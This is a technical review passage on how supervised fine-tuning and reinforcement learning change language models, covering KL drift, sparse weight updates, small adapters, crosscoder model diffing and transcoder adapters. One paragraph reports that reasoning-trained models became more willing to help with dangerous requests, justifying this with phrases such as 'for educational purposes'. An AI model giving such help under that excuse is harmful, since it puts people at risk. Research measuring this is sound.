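The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the base model begins an email with "Dear" 90% of the time and with "Hi" the other 10%. If training changes the split to 85:15, the divergence is 0.01, and if it changes it to 50:50, the divergence is 0.37. On instruction-following prompts, Huan and colleagues measured 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained with thinking off.

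In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best evidence that this kind of drift matters. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured what each version forgot on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models forgot very little and the SFT models forgot a lot.

To find out why, the researchers needed many training runs that each took little compute, so they built a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. For an image of an even number, any even digit counts as a correct answer. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change accounted for 34%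 to 58%, and those of activation change for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

RL tends to produce a small divergence because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose the network labels an image of a 4 as "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and "7" 20% of the time. RL rewards both even answers, so it can remove the 7s and keep the 4s and 2s in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. SFT with the label "8" would have to move nearly all the probability to an answer the network almost never gave. Either method would teach the network to classify the image correctly as even, but SFT would move it much further.

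Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the SFT labels. When they chose correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL. These results are strong evidence that the data matter more than the training method, at least in the small network. But they measured only forgetting, so their proposed law doesn't cover gains on tasks the model had never done well.

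### Which weights changed

Comparing weights takes even less compute, because it doesn't require running the models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After SFT, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged. When they repeated two of the RL runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models that performed at least as well.

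Low numerical precision explains much of this sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00003 disappears in rounding. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate, which roughly sets how far a weight moves in one step, was 0.000001 for RL and 0.00005 for SFT. RL would need about thirty steps in the same direction to change the stored value, while one SFT step could be enough. The fifty-fold difference in learning rate may also explain some of the SFT model's extra drift, apart from any effect of the training method itself.

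When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, accuracy stayed the same and the sparsity vanished. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that a higher RL learning rate also removed most of the sparsity. They argue, however, that precision only amplifies a real pattern, because the training software accumulates small changes at higher precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes an RL run in which more than 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, but small changes built up and appeared later.

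Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five RL models that others had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, against about 0.43 expected by chance. They then rewrote some layers of another model in different coordinates, without changing what the model computes, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. The starting model therefore seems to influence which weights RL changes, whatever the training data. That makes a map of changed weights less useful for predicting transfer, because models that learned different skills could have similar maps.

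Researchers disagree about which layers change most. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed nearly all layers to a similar extent, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that both RL and SFT concentrate their changes in the middle layers. It also reports that SFT alters the final matrix that produces token probabilities. Each weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and Zhu and colleagues found that SFT rotated these dominant directions considerably while RL barely moved them.

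As with forgetting, the source of the training text seems to matter more than whether the method is called SFT or RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged. A preference-training method that they class as RL left only about 7% unchanged when the model trained on text it hadn't written.

### How small a change is enough

To look for a smaller change with much the same effect as full training, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, froze all the original weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a small adapter. For a weight matrix W with input x, the adapted output is

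y = Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are trained vectors. The adapter measures how strongly the input points along a, and adds that amount of b to the output. This is a rank-1 adapter, because everything it adds to one matrix's output lies along a single direction. Ward and colleagues put one on every attention and MLP matrix, and trained them all by SFT on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Together they contained less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

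They compared the result with ordinary SFT of every weight, using a measure called the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (adapter score − base score) / (full training score − base score)

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

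AIME has only 30 problems, and the 73% is the adapter's gain of eight problems divided by full training's gain of eleven. Removing the MLP adapters did far more damage than removing the attention adapters, which suggests looking for the changed computation in the MLPs first. An attempt to steer the model along the adapter's directions was inconclusive.

RL can work with an even smaller change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, by training 13 parameters. SFT needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Thirteen parameters can't hold much new mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that RL mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has.

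An adapter acts on every token, so training a small number of weights can still change behaviour a lot. Ward and colleagues tested their adapter mostly on mathematics-related problems, so its effect on other skills is unknown. S1.1-32B, a model in Huan and colleagues' survey, has the same base model and apparently the same training data as the adapter. Its TI_non was −37.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

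The evidence on drift seems to support a popular slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. According to the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained a model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. SFT did well on familiar versions of the tasks and poorly on altered ones, while RL improved performance on both. But the model needed some SFT before RL so that it would follow instructions and answer in a stable format.

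Later experiments suggest that weak SFT data caused much of the difference. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed SFT's weaker generalization to training prompts that never varied. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that SFT generalized as well as RL when both had the same total budget of sampled solutions, and better when the SFT data also came from a mixture of sources.

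Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, challenge Huan and colleagues' result. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics, small gains elsewhere and worse instruction-following. Over eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell, then recovered and finished above the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

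Huan and colleagues trained their SFT model for about 140 updates, compared with 640 in the longer run, so they may have tested it near the bottom of this dip. During the dip, Ren and colleagues' models wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches. The answers became shorter as the scores recovered.

Longer training didn't always help. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality cut the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score to 20.4%. But training on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised its coding score to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%. This is good evidence that a procedure transferred, since the game contains almost no coding or science.

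Training on long mathematical reasoning also changed behavior outside mathematics, and made the model more willing to answer dangerous requests. In 67% of its responses, it justified helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes", compared with 6% for the base model.

Ren and colleagues' SFT model beat their RL model on all five reasoning benchmarks when both were trained on the same problems for the same number of updates. Results on general skills were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation, but the result shows that the training method alone doesn't reliably predict transfer.

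Ren and colleagues released their intermediate models, so the drift explanation would also be easy to test by measuring drift throughout the dip and recovery. If the model keeps moving away from its starting point while its scores recover, a small shift can't be necessary for good transfer.

### Distance without direction

Small drift can explain why a model keeps its old skills, but not where a new one comes from, since a model that hadn't changed at all would also keep its old skills. This matters for interpreting Huan and colleagues' TI_non, because much of the difference between SFT and RL on non-reasoning tasks comes from skills that SFT damaged.

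In a made-up example, a model's activations have two coordinates. It follows instructions if the first coordinate is at least 3, and it checks its work if the second is at least 3. The base model's activation is (4, 1), and three kinds of training each move it to a different point.

| Model | Activation | Distance moved | Follows instructions | Checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, 1) | 0 | Yes | No |
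| A | (4, 4) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | No | No |
| C | (4, 2) | 1 | Yes | No |

Models A and B moved equally far, but A gained a useful skill and B lost one. Model C moved least and would look safest by any measure of drift, but it gained no skill that could transfer.

In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, SFT with long reasoning and RL also moved the model almost the same distance on non-reasoning tasks (PCA shifts of 38.2 and 36.9), but TI_non was −41 for SFT and +29 for RL. Among the released models, the RL model General-Reasoner moved 64.8 on these tasks and improved, while S1.1-32B moved only 7.5 and got worse.

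In a real model, unlike the invented one, we can't simply see which coordinate controls which skill. Researchers have to find the meaningful directions before they can ask which ones training changed, as they have done in feature-level comparisons of SFT and RL.

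## Comparing the features of two models with crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate directions in one model, while a crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for every model in the comparison. If a separate SAE were trained on each model, each would learn its own dictionary, and the 500th feature in one would have no particular relation to the 500th in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this as a reason to learn a shared dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, and asked readers to treat it as preliminary work.

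### One dictionary, two sets of directions

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through both models and records both activations at the same layer for every token. An encoder turns each pair of activations into one number per feature:

f_j = ReLU(u_j · h_base + v_j · h_trained + c_j)

Here h_base and h_trained are the two activations, training sets the vectors u and v and the number c, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result, f_j, is the strength of feature j at that token, and it is the same for both models. Each feature has two directions, however, and two decoders use them to rebuild the two activations separately:

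ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_base,j + constant

ĥ_trained = Σ f_j d_trained,j + constant

Training then minimises

loss = |h_base − ĥ_base|² + |h_trained − ĥ_trained|² + λ Σ f_j (|d_base,j| + |d_trained,j|)

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The third is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive by charging each active one in proportion to its strength and to the lengths of its two directions. The number λ sets the price.

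If only the trained model uses a concept, the concept's direction in the base model doesn't improve the reconstruction but still adds to the penalty, so training shortens that direction towards zero. The penalty does this because it adds the lengths of the two directions separately. For lengths of 0.1 and 2.0, removing the short direction lowers the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, as an ordinary SAE would, removing the short one would lower it by only 0.0025.

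A researcher can therefore compare the two lengths to see which model uses a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this ratio, which they took from Lindsey and colleagues:

ratio = ½ × [1 + (|d_trained| − |d_base|) / max(|d_trained|, |d_base|)]

They count a feature as base-only if the ratio is at most 0.1, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as new if it is at least 0.9. Features with ratios outside these ranges get no label.

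Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active when a model has just finished a calculation and is about to check it. Its direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the reasoning-trained model. At a token where its strength is 4, it adds a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 8 to the reasoning-trained model's. Its penalty there is 4 × (0.1 + 2.0) = 8.4, multiplied by λ. Its ratio is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, so it counts as new. If the base direction had length 1.8, the ratio would be 0.55 and the feature would count as shared. At length 0.5, the ratio would be 0.875 and the feature would get neither label. A feature counts as new only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its trained one.

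### How a shared feature comes to look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can shorten a feature's base direction even when the concept is present in both models. A short base direction alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is new.

They call the first **complete shrinkage**. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that λ is 2 and that a concept contributes 2.0 to the trained model's activation and 0.9 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount a of a contribution of size s, the loss is (s − a)² + 2a. For the trained model, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs 1.0, which gives a loss of 3, compared with 4 if it leaves the concept out. For the base model, leaving the concept out gives a loss of 0.81, and reconstructing any of it gives a higher loss. Training therefore sets the base direction to exactly zero, and the ratio is 1.0. The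 true contributions would have given 0.775, which is too low for the concept to count as new.

The second, **latent decoupling**, happens when the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. A shared feature with strength 4 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. The crosscoder could instead learn a base-only feature and a new feature, each with strength 4 and one direction of length 1. The total penalty is also 8 and the reconstruction is identical, so both versions have the same loss. The split version works better when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different text, because one shared strength can't fit both models.

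To detect false labels, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). They take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple, β, of its direction in the trained model that best fits the base model's activations wherever the feature is active. They then do the same for the trained model's activations. The ratio of the first β to the second is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. For example, suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens and the trained model has the concept at strength 2 on all of them, so its β is 2. If the base model has the concept at the same strength on only 70 of those tokens, its β is 1.4. The ratio is 0.7, so the feature is mostly not new.

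The same calculation can also show which artefact is responsible. The cause is shrinkage if the missing concept is in the part of the base model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling if it is in the part that other features reconstructed.

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder weights each feature activation by the lengths of the feature's directions, keeps the n × k strongest, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept in two now uses two of the n × k activations instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

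They trained both kinds of crosscoder on several pairs of models. The table shows how many features the length ratio labelled as new and how many of those labels were false (scaling ratio above 0.6).

| Model pair | L1: new | L1: false | BatchTopK: new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
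| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the first Gemma pair, BatchTopK labelled fewer features than the L1 crosscoder but found more genuinely new ones. It had 301 features with a scaling ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder, although most of the 301 fell short of the 0.9 cut-off. Many were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked about the model's own feelings, and several others on different kinds of requests that the chat model refuses.

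Minder and colleagues also checked whether the length ratio picks out features that affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26, added a set of features along their chat-model directions, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the real chat model's. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest ratios, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% at the start of a response, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest ratios did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse.

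The last row of the table matters most for reasoning. Nvidia took a model that had already learned to reason by distillation and trained it further with a long course of RL. An investigator using the standard crosscoder would have reported 59 new reasoning features, nearly all of them false. The better crosscoder found none, and only two of its features had a scaling ratio below 0.4. This fits the view that RL mostly reuses what the model already has. But the starting model had already learned long reasoning from a teacher, so the comparison can't show what the first round of reasoning training adds.

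### Features for reflection and checking

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on DeepSeek's 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter distilled Qwen models and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and used activations from halfway through the model. The training text was 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, plus 200 million tokens of general text.

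Most features were shared by the two models. Baek and Tegmark used a language model to describe the 100 features most specific to the distilled model, and these included one for self-reflection and one for verification. The self-reflection feature was active just after "Wait" or "But", when the model began to recheck a step, in both a geometry problem and a programming puzzle. The verification feature was active when the model tested a program's output and when it checked an algebraic expansion. Features that work across mathematics and code might help explain transfer, although here the training data covered both fields.

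The researchers tested these features by ablation, removing frequently active ones whose directions were longer in the distilled model than in the base model. They measured the effect on words that mark four kinds of reasoning, such as "Wait" for self-reflection and "Therefore" for deduction. The distilled model's scores for those words fell sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. This is good evidence that the features matter in the distilled model, but weaker evidence that the base model doesn't use them, because removing a feature with a shorter direction in the base model takes less away from that model. The cut-off also included features whose directions were only slightly longer in the distilled model.

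Adding one feature's direction made the distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5 − 1?" and check its answer repeatedly. Steering with another feature, which Baek and Tegmark think is related to deduction, shortened the reasoning. Asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the unsteered model found 64, then considered whether the sequence might involve multiplication and worked through several more checks. The steered model identified the constant difference, added 16 and stopped.

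Baek and Tegmark steered a base model with the corresponding features but could not make it correct itself more often. They concluded that the base model's version of the self-reflection feature merely tracks the word "wait". But Venhoff and colleagues induced such behaviours in base models using steering directions they found in a different way, so the failure may reflect the directions Baek and Tegmark used rather than a missing ability.

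Their crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, before Minder and colleagues had published the problems with it, so some of their "unique" features may be shared by both models. The average length ratio was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which they took as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. The ratio could also be higher because the larger distilled model has longer activations. Minder and colleagues found that longer activations in Gemma's chat model shifted the whole distribution of ratios upwards.

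### What happens just before "wait"

A reasoning model's decision to reconsider should be visible in its activations before it writes "wait". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for it by training L1 crosscoders with 32,768 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, focusing on layer 15.

Troitskii and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on the probability of "wait", because measuring it directly by removing features one at a time would take one run of the model per feature for every piece of text. They calculated how quickly the probability would change as the activation moved along a feature's direction, and multiplied this by the feature's strength. They averaged the results over 620 passages that ended just before a first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised its probability most and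 the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that raised the probability were mostly active on backtracking, as expected. Those that lowered it were more varied, with some active when the model restarted from an earlier step and others when it finished reasoning and stated an answer. The features that lowered the probability also seemed more often specific to the reasoning-trained model, which suggests that training teaches a model when to stop reconsidering as well as when to start. Troitskii and colleagues warn against relying too much on these labels, given the artefacts in L1 crosscoders.

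On a problem about three primes that add up to 100, steering with different features made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or recall irrelevant facts. Strongly adding some of the features that raised the probability of "wait" only made the model repeat the word.

Troitskii and colleagues then tested four features on 100 problems from MATH500, steering only the first 100 tokens of each response. The unsteered model solved 81 of the problems. With each of the three features that lower the probability of "wait", the model solved between 79 and 84, and the median response grew by 21% to 39%. With the one feature that raises the probability, responses grew by 45% and the model solved only 61. No feature clearly improved accuracy. The steering was very strong, since they added a vector one and a half times as long as the activation itself, so the fall to 61 may be due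 to the size of the vector rather than the meaning of the feature.

A feature can control how long a model deliberates without contributing much to its skill, as with the hesitation features that Hu and colleagues removed. To explain a gain in accuracy, an investigator has to test how each feature affects accuracy, not just whether it visibly changes the model's style.

### Does fine-tuning repurpose old features?

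*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, gives new features a smaller role. In the models it studied, SFT on written reasoning had improved reasoning but badly damaged general performance. Crosscoder analysis indicated that this training had repurposed features shared by the base and finetuned models and suppressed features that only the base model used. Steering base models with the features responsible for reasoning improved their performance by 3.46%.

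The researchers also repeated the training while blocking its effect through one group of features at a time. The model didn't learn to reason when they blocked the shared features, but it still learned when they blocked the base-only features. They conclude that the model could have learned to reason without suppressing the base-only features, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting.

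The result for shared features is less informative than it seems. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma, shared features outnumbered base-only ones by 37 to 1. If the ratio was similar here, blocking the shared features would have prevented nearly all learning, whatever those features did. A better control would block an equally large random set of shared features and leave the suspected reasoning features free to change.

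The paper's conclusion also conflicts with Venhoff and colleagues' suggestion that distillation adds mechanisms the base model lacked. A steering gain of 3.46% is too small to settle the matter, since distillation could still have added such mechanisms.

The change may be easier to isolate for a narrower skill. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traced a model's use of external tools after RL to one feature. Tool use is probably a better target than reasoning in general because it has a recognisable format and a clear starting point.

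### Training on the difference

BatchTopK removes the false labels, but a crosscoder is still biased toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the quota has room for one more feature. A shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is chosen over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in the trained model only. A feature exclusive to the trained model therefore has to reduce the error by an unusually large amount to be included, which often means that it is active on a lot of text. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

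*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a simpler method, which is to subtract the base model's activation from the trained model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. In the made-up example with two coordinates, where the base model's activation was (4, 1), Model A's difference is (0, 3) and Model B's is (−3, 0). Both have length 3, but the SAE would learn different features for them because they point in different directions. Training didn't change Model A's first coordinate, so the SAE doesn't need any features to represent it.

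Dumas and colleagues compared the two methods on the Gemma pair, using the same test of next-token probabilities. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap between the base and chat models. The part of the activations it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much behaviourally useful information as it captured. The two overlap, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the part it missed closed only 30%. Even a small difference SAE with 2,304 features closed 82%.

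The crosscoder's shortfall is particularly worrying for reasoning, because most of the behaviour an investigator wants to explain in a chain of reasoning comes long after the start. In Minder and colleagues' tests, crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored but only 59% over full responses. These figures come from chat training, though, and reasoning training may change later tokens in ways that are easier to capture.

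A difference SAE is probably the better first choice when the two models come from the same checkpoint and the goal is to find whatever changed. But a difference of (0, 3) is the same whether the base model began with 0 or 1 along that direction, so the investigator still needs latent scaling or the original activations to check whether the concept was already there. A BatchTopK crosscoder is more useful for seeing old and new features side by side, for example to test whether training repurposed a shared one. One can also train an SAE on the reasoning-trained model alone and apply latent scaling to its features. According to Dumas and colleagues, this also finds interpretable features, but it can miss a feature that the trained model has begun to use in a new setting.

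An ordinary crosscoder can miss very small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the two models. The paper tests it on ten models with known, narrow fine-tuning, and counts a success only when steering confirms the feature's role. This version succeeded on all ten, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. This may be a reason for caution about the missing features in Nvidia's model, since RL often changes activations only slightly and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder might have missed the changes.

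### Comparing models from different families

Subtracting one model's activations from another's only works if their coordinates correspond, as they roughly do for a model before and after fine-tuning. Models from different families lack this correspondence, and their activation vectors may even differ in length. A crosscoder can still compare them because each model has its own decoder.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models split text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched activations that covered the same stretches of text. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, which removes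 the disadvantage that model-specific features would otherwise have relative to shared ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false lead. False leads are a bigger problem in a study of transfer, because an investigator with many candidate features and few test domains will find some that fit the results by chance.

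The length ratio is uninformative for a reserved feature because the design sets one length to zero. As a separate check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a direct linear translation from one model's activations to the other's. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with its translation, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. Features from the divided dictionary were more likely than those from a standard crosscoder to have an effect that didn't carry over.

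The differences they highlight concern politics and copyright rather than reasoning. For example, one feature in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. But the method could help explain why the same training sometimes works in one model family and not in another, as happened with Stojanovski and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models. Researchers could use a crosscoder to look for features that only the Qwen model has. It would also find every other difference between the two families, so it is a poor way to isolate what reasoning training changed.

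### One layer and one choice of text

Most of these crosscoders cover a single layer near the middle of the model, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. A feature that looks new at that layer may be one that the base model computes a few layers later, and a feature that forms near the end of the model won't appear. Training crosscoders at other layers would help but would take more computation.

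The training text also limits what a crosscoder can find. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* left out Gemma's official chat format, including the special markers around each turn, because the format often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues kept the markers and found that 40% of their new chat features were active mainly on them. They suggest that the missing markers and a smaller dictionary help explain why the replication found fewer such features.

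Reasoning models often have similar markers around their reasoning, and leaving those out of the text could hide features that switch the model into a reasoning style. Baek and Tegmark's text has a different limitation. Half of it was written by DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of the models they studied, on the subjects it taught them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses the same mixture of text to compare a base model with its SFT and RL versions in a three-model crosscoder. An investigator studying transfer to law would want plenty of legal reasoning in the mixture, because a crosscoder is unlikely to learn a feature that is rarely active during its training.

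### From a new direction to a new ability

Even a feature that passes latent scaling may not correspond to a new ability. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a supposedly new feature pointed in almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. In such cases, both models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places. For example, the base model might represent "check this result" only when processing a textbook, while the trained model does so throughout its own reasoning. A crosscoder could then show a new feature even though only the timing has changed. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of use, and the main explanations of reasoning training differ on which of these occurs.

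Some features may respond only to a particular word, such as "wait", rather than represent a concept. Such a feature would appear in any model that writes the word often, so separate tests are needed to show that a feature represents more than the word.

An ability can also change without producing any new feature. Nvidia's researchers claim that their long RL training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, yet the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no new features in that model. If both findings are right, the model may have learned to combine existing features or to use them at better moments. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a rule for when to use features coordinates many operations over a long response, which makes it hard to break down into single directions.

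A crosscoder describes a model's activations but not the computation that produces them. If the checking feature is stronger in the trained model, the cause could be a change in almost any earlier layer. Finding that change requires examining the parts of the model that write to the residual stream, and Ward and colleagues' results suggest starting with the MLPs.

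## Tracing the changed computation with transcoder adapters

A crosscoder can show that a feature is stronger in the reasoning-trained model, but not which part of the model now produces it. Transcoder adapters can help locate that part, at least within the MLPs. Hu and colleagues put the base model's MLPs back into a reasoning-trained model and trained a small network, the adapter, at every layer to supply the difference between the reasoning-trained MLP's output and the base MLP's. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

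### A correction for each MLP

With the adapter T in place, each layer of this stand-in model computes

h′ = h + Attn_trained(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

and the adapter itself computes

f_j = ReLU(u_j · h′ + c_j)

T(h′) = Σ f_j d_j + constant

The vector u_j determines what feature j responds to in the MLP's input, and d_j is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. Each of the model's 28 layers has 8,192 features, about 229,000 in all. Training the adapters leaves all other weights fixed.

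Suppose that for some token the base MLP outputs (2, 0) and the trained MLP outputs (2, 3). The adapter only has to add (0, 3), which one feature with strength 1.5 and direction (0, 2) can do. A network that reproduced the trained MLP's whole output would also need features for (2, 0). This helps explain why the adapters need an average of only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer, while networks that reconstruct the whole output typically need 20 to 200.

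The training loss has five terms. One is the KL divergence between the stand-in's next-token probabilities and the trained model's, which makes the final predictions match. The stand-in could match them through different internal computation, so another term penalises the distance between the two models' activations at every layer. Even a small difference in activations can matter if it lies along an important direction. Two "bridging" terms therefore pass the stand-in's activations at a randomly chosen layer through the rest of the trained model, and vice versa, and penalise any change in the predictions. The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive. When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging terms, the activations stayed close to the trained model's, but predictions became substantially worse in models that mixed layers from the two.

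In crosscoders, the L1 penalty could make a shared feature look new by shrinking its base direction to zero. Adapter features avoid this problem because they have no base direction. An adapter feature that improves the match adds something the base MLP left out, but it may still respond to something old. For example, a feature that raises the probability of "Wait" when an answer has just appeared might depend on a signal that the base model already computes.

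### How closely the stand-in matches

The stand-in keeps the trained model's attention and its embeddings, the vectors that tokens start from. If those were enough to produce reasoning, their effect would be wrongly attributed to the adapter. Hu and colleagues therefore built a hybrid model as a control, with trained attention and embeddings, base MLPs and no adapter. They also fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly, without a sparsity constraint, to estimate how closely any change to the MLPs could match the distilled model using the same training text. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's, over 5 million tokens of text that the distilled model generated.

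| Model | Top choice differs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per layer) | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with least sparse adapter (about 10 per layer) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapter closes about three-quarters of the gap between the hybrid and the fine-tuned MLPs, with about three active features per token across all 28 layers. Some of the remaining 8.5% probably comes from differences in training text. The adapters and the fine-tuned MLPs learned from 50,000 solutions by one teacher, QwQ-32B, while the distilled model had learned from 800,000 solutions by a different teacher.

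Agreement on single tokens doesn't guarantee good answers, because at 9.2% disagreement the two models differ on about 900 tokens in a 10,000-token reply. The adapters still typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain from reasoning training on four benchmarks. Their replies were about as long as the distilled model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. The hybrid's replies averaged about 1,200 tokens, and it scored only 5.0% on AIME25.

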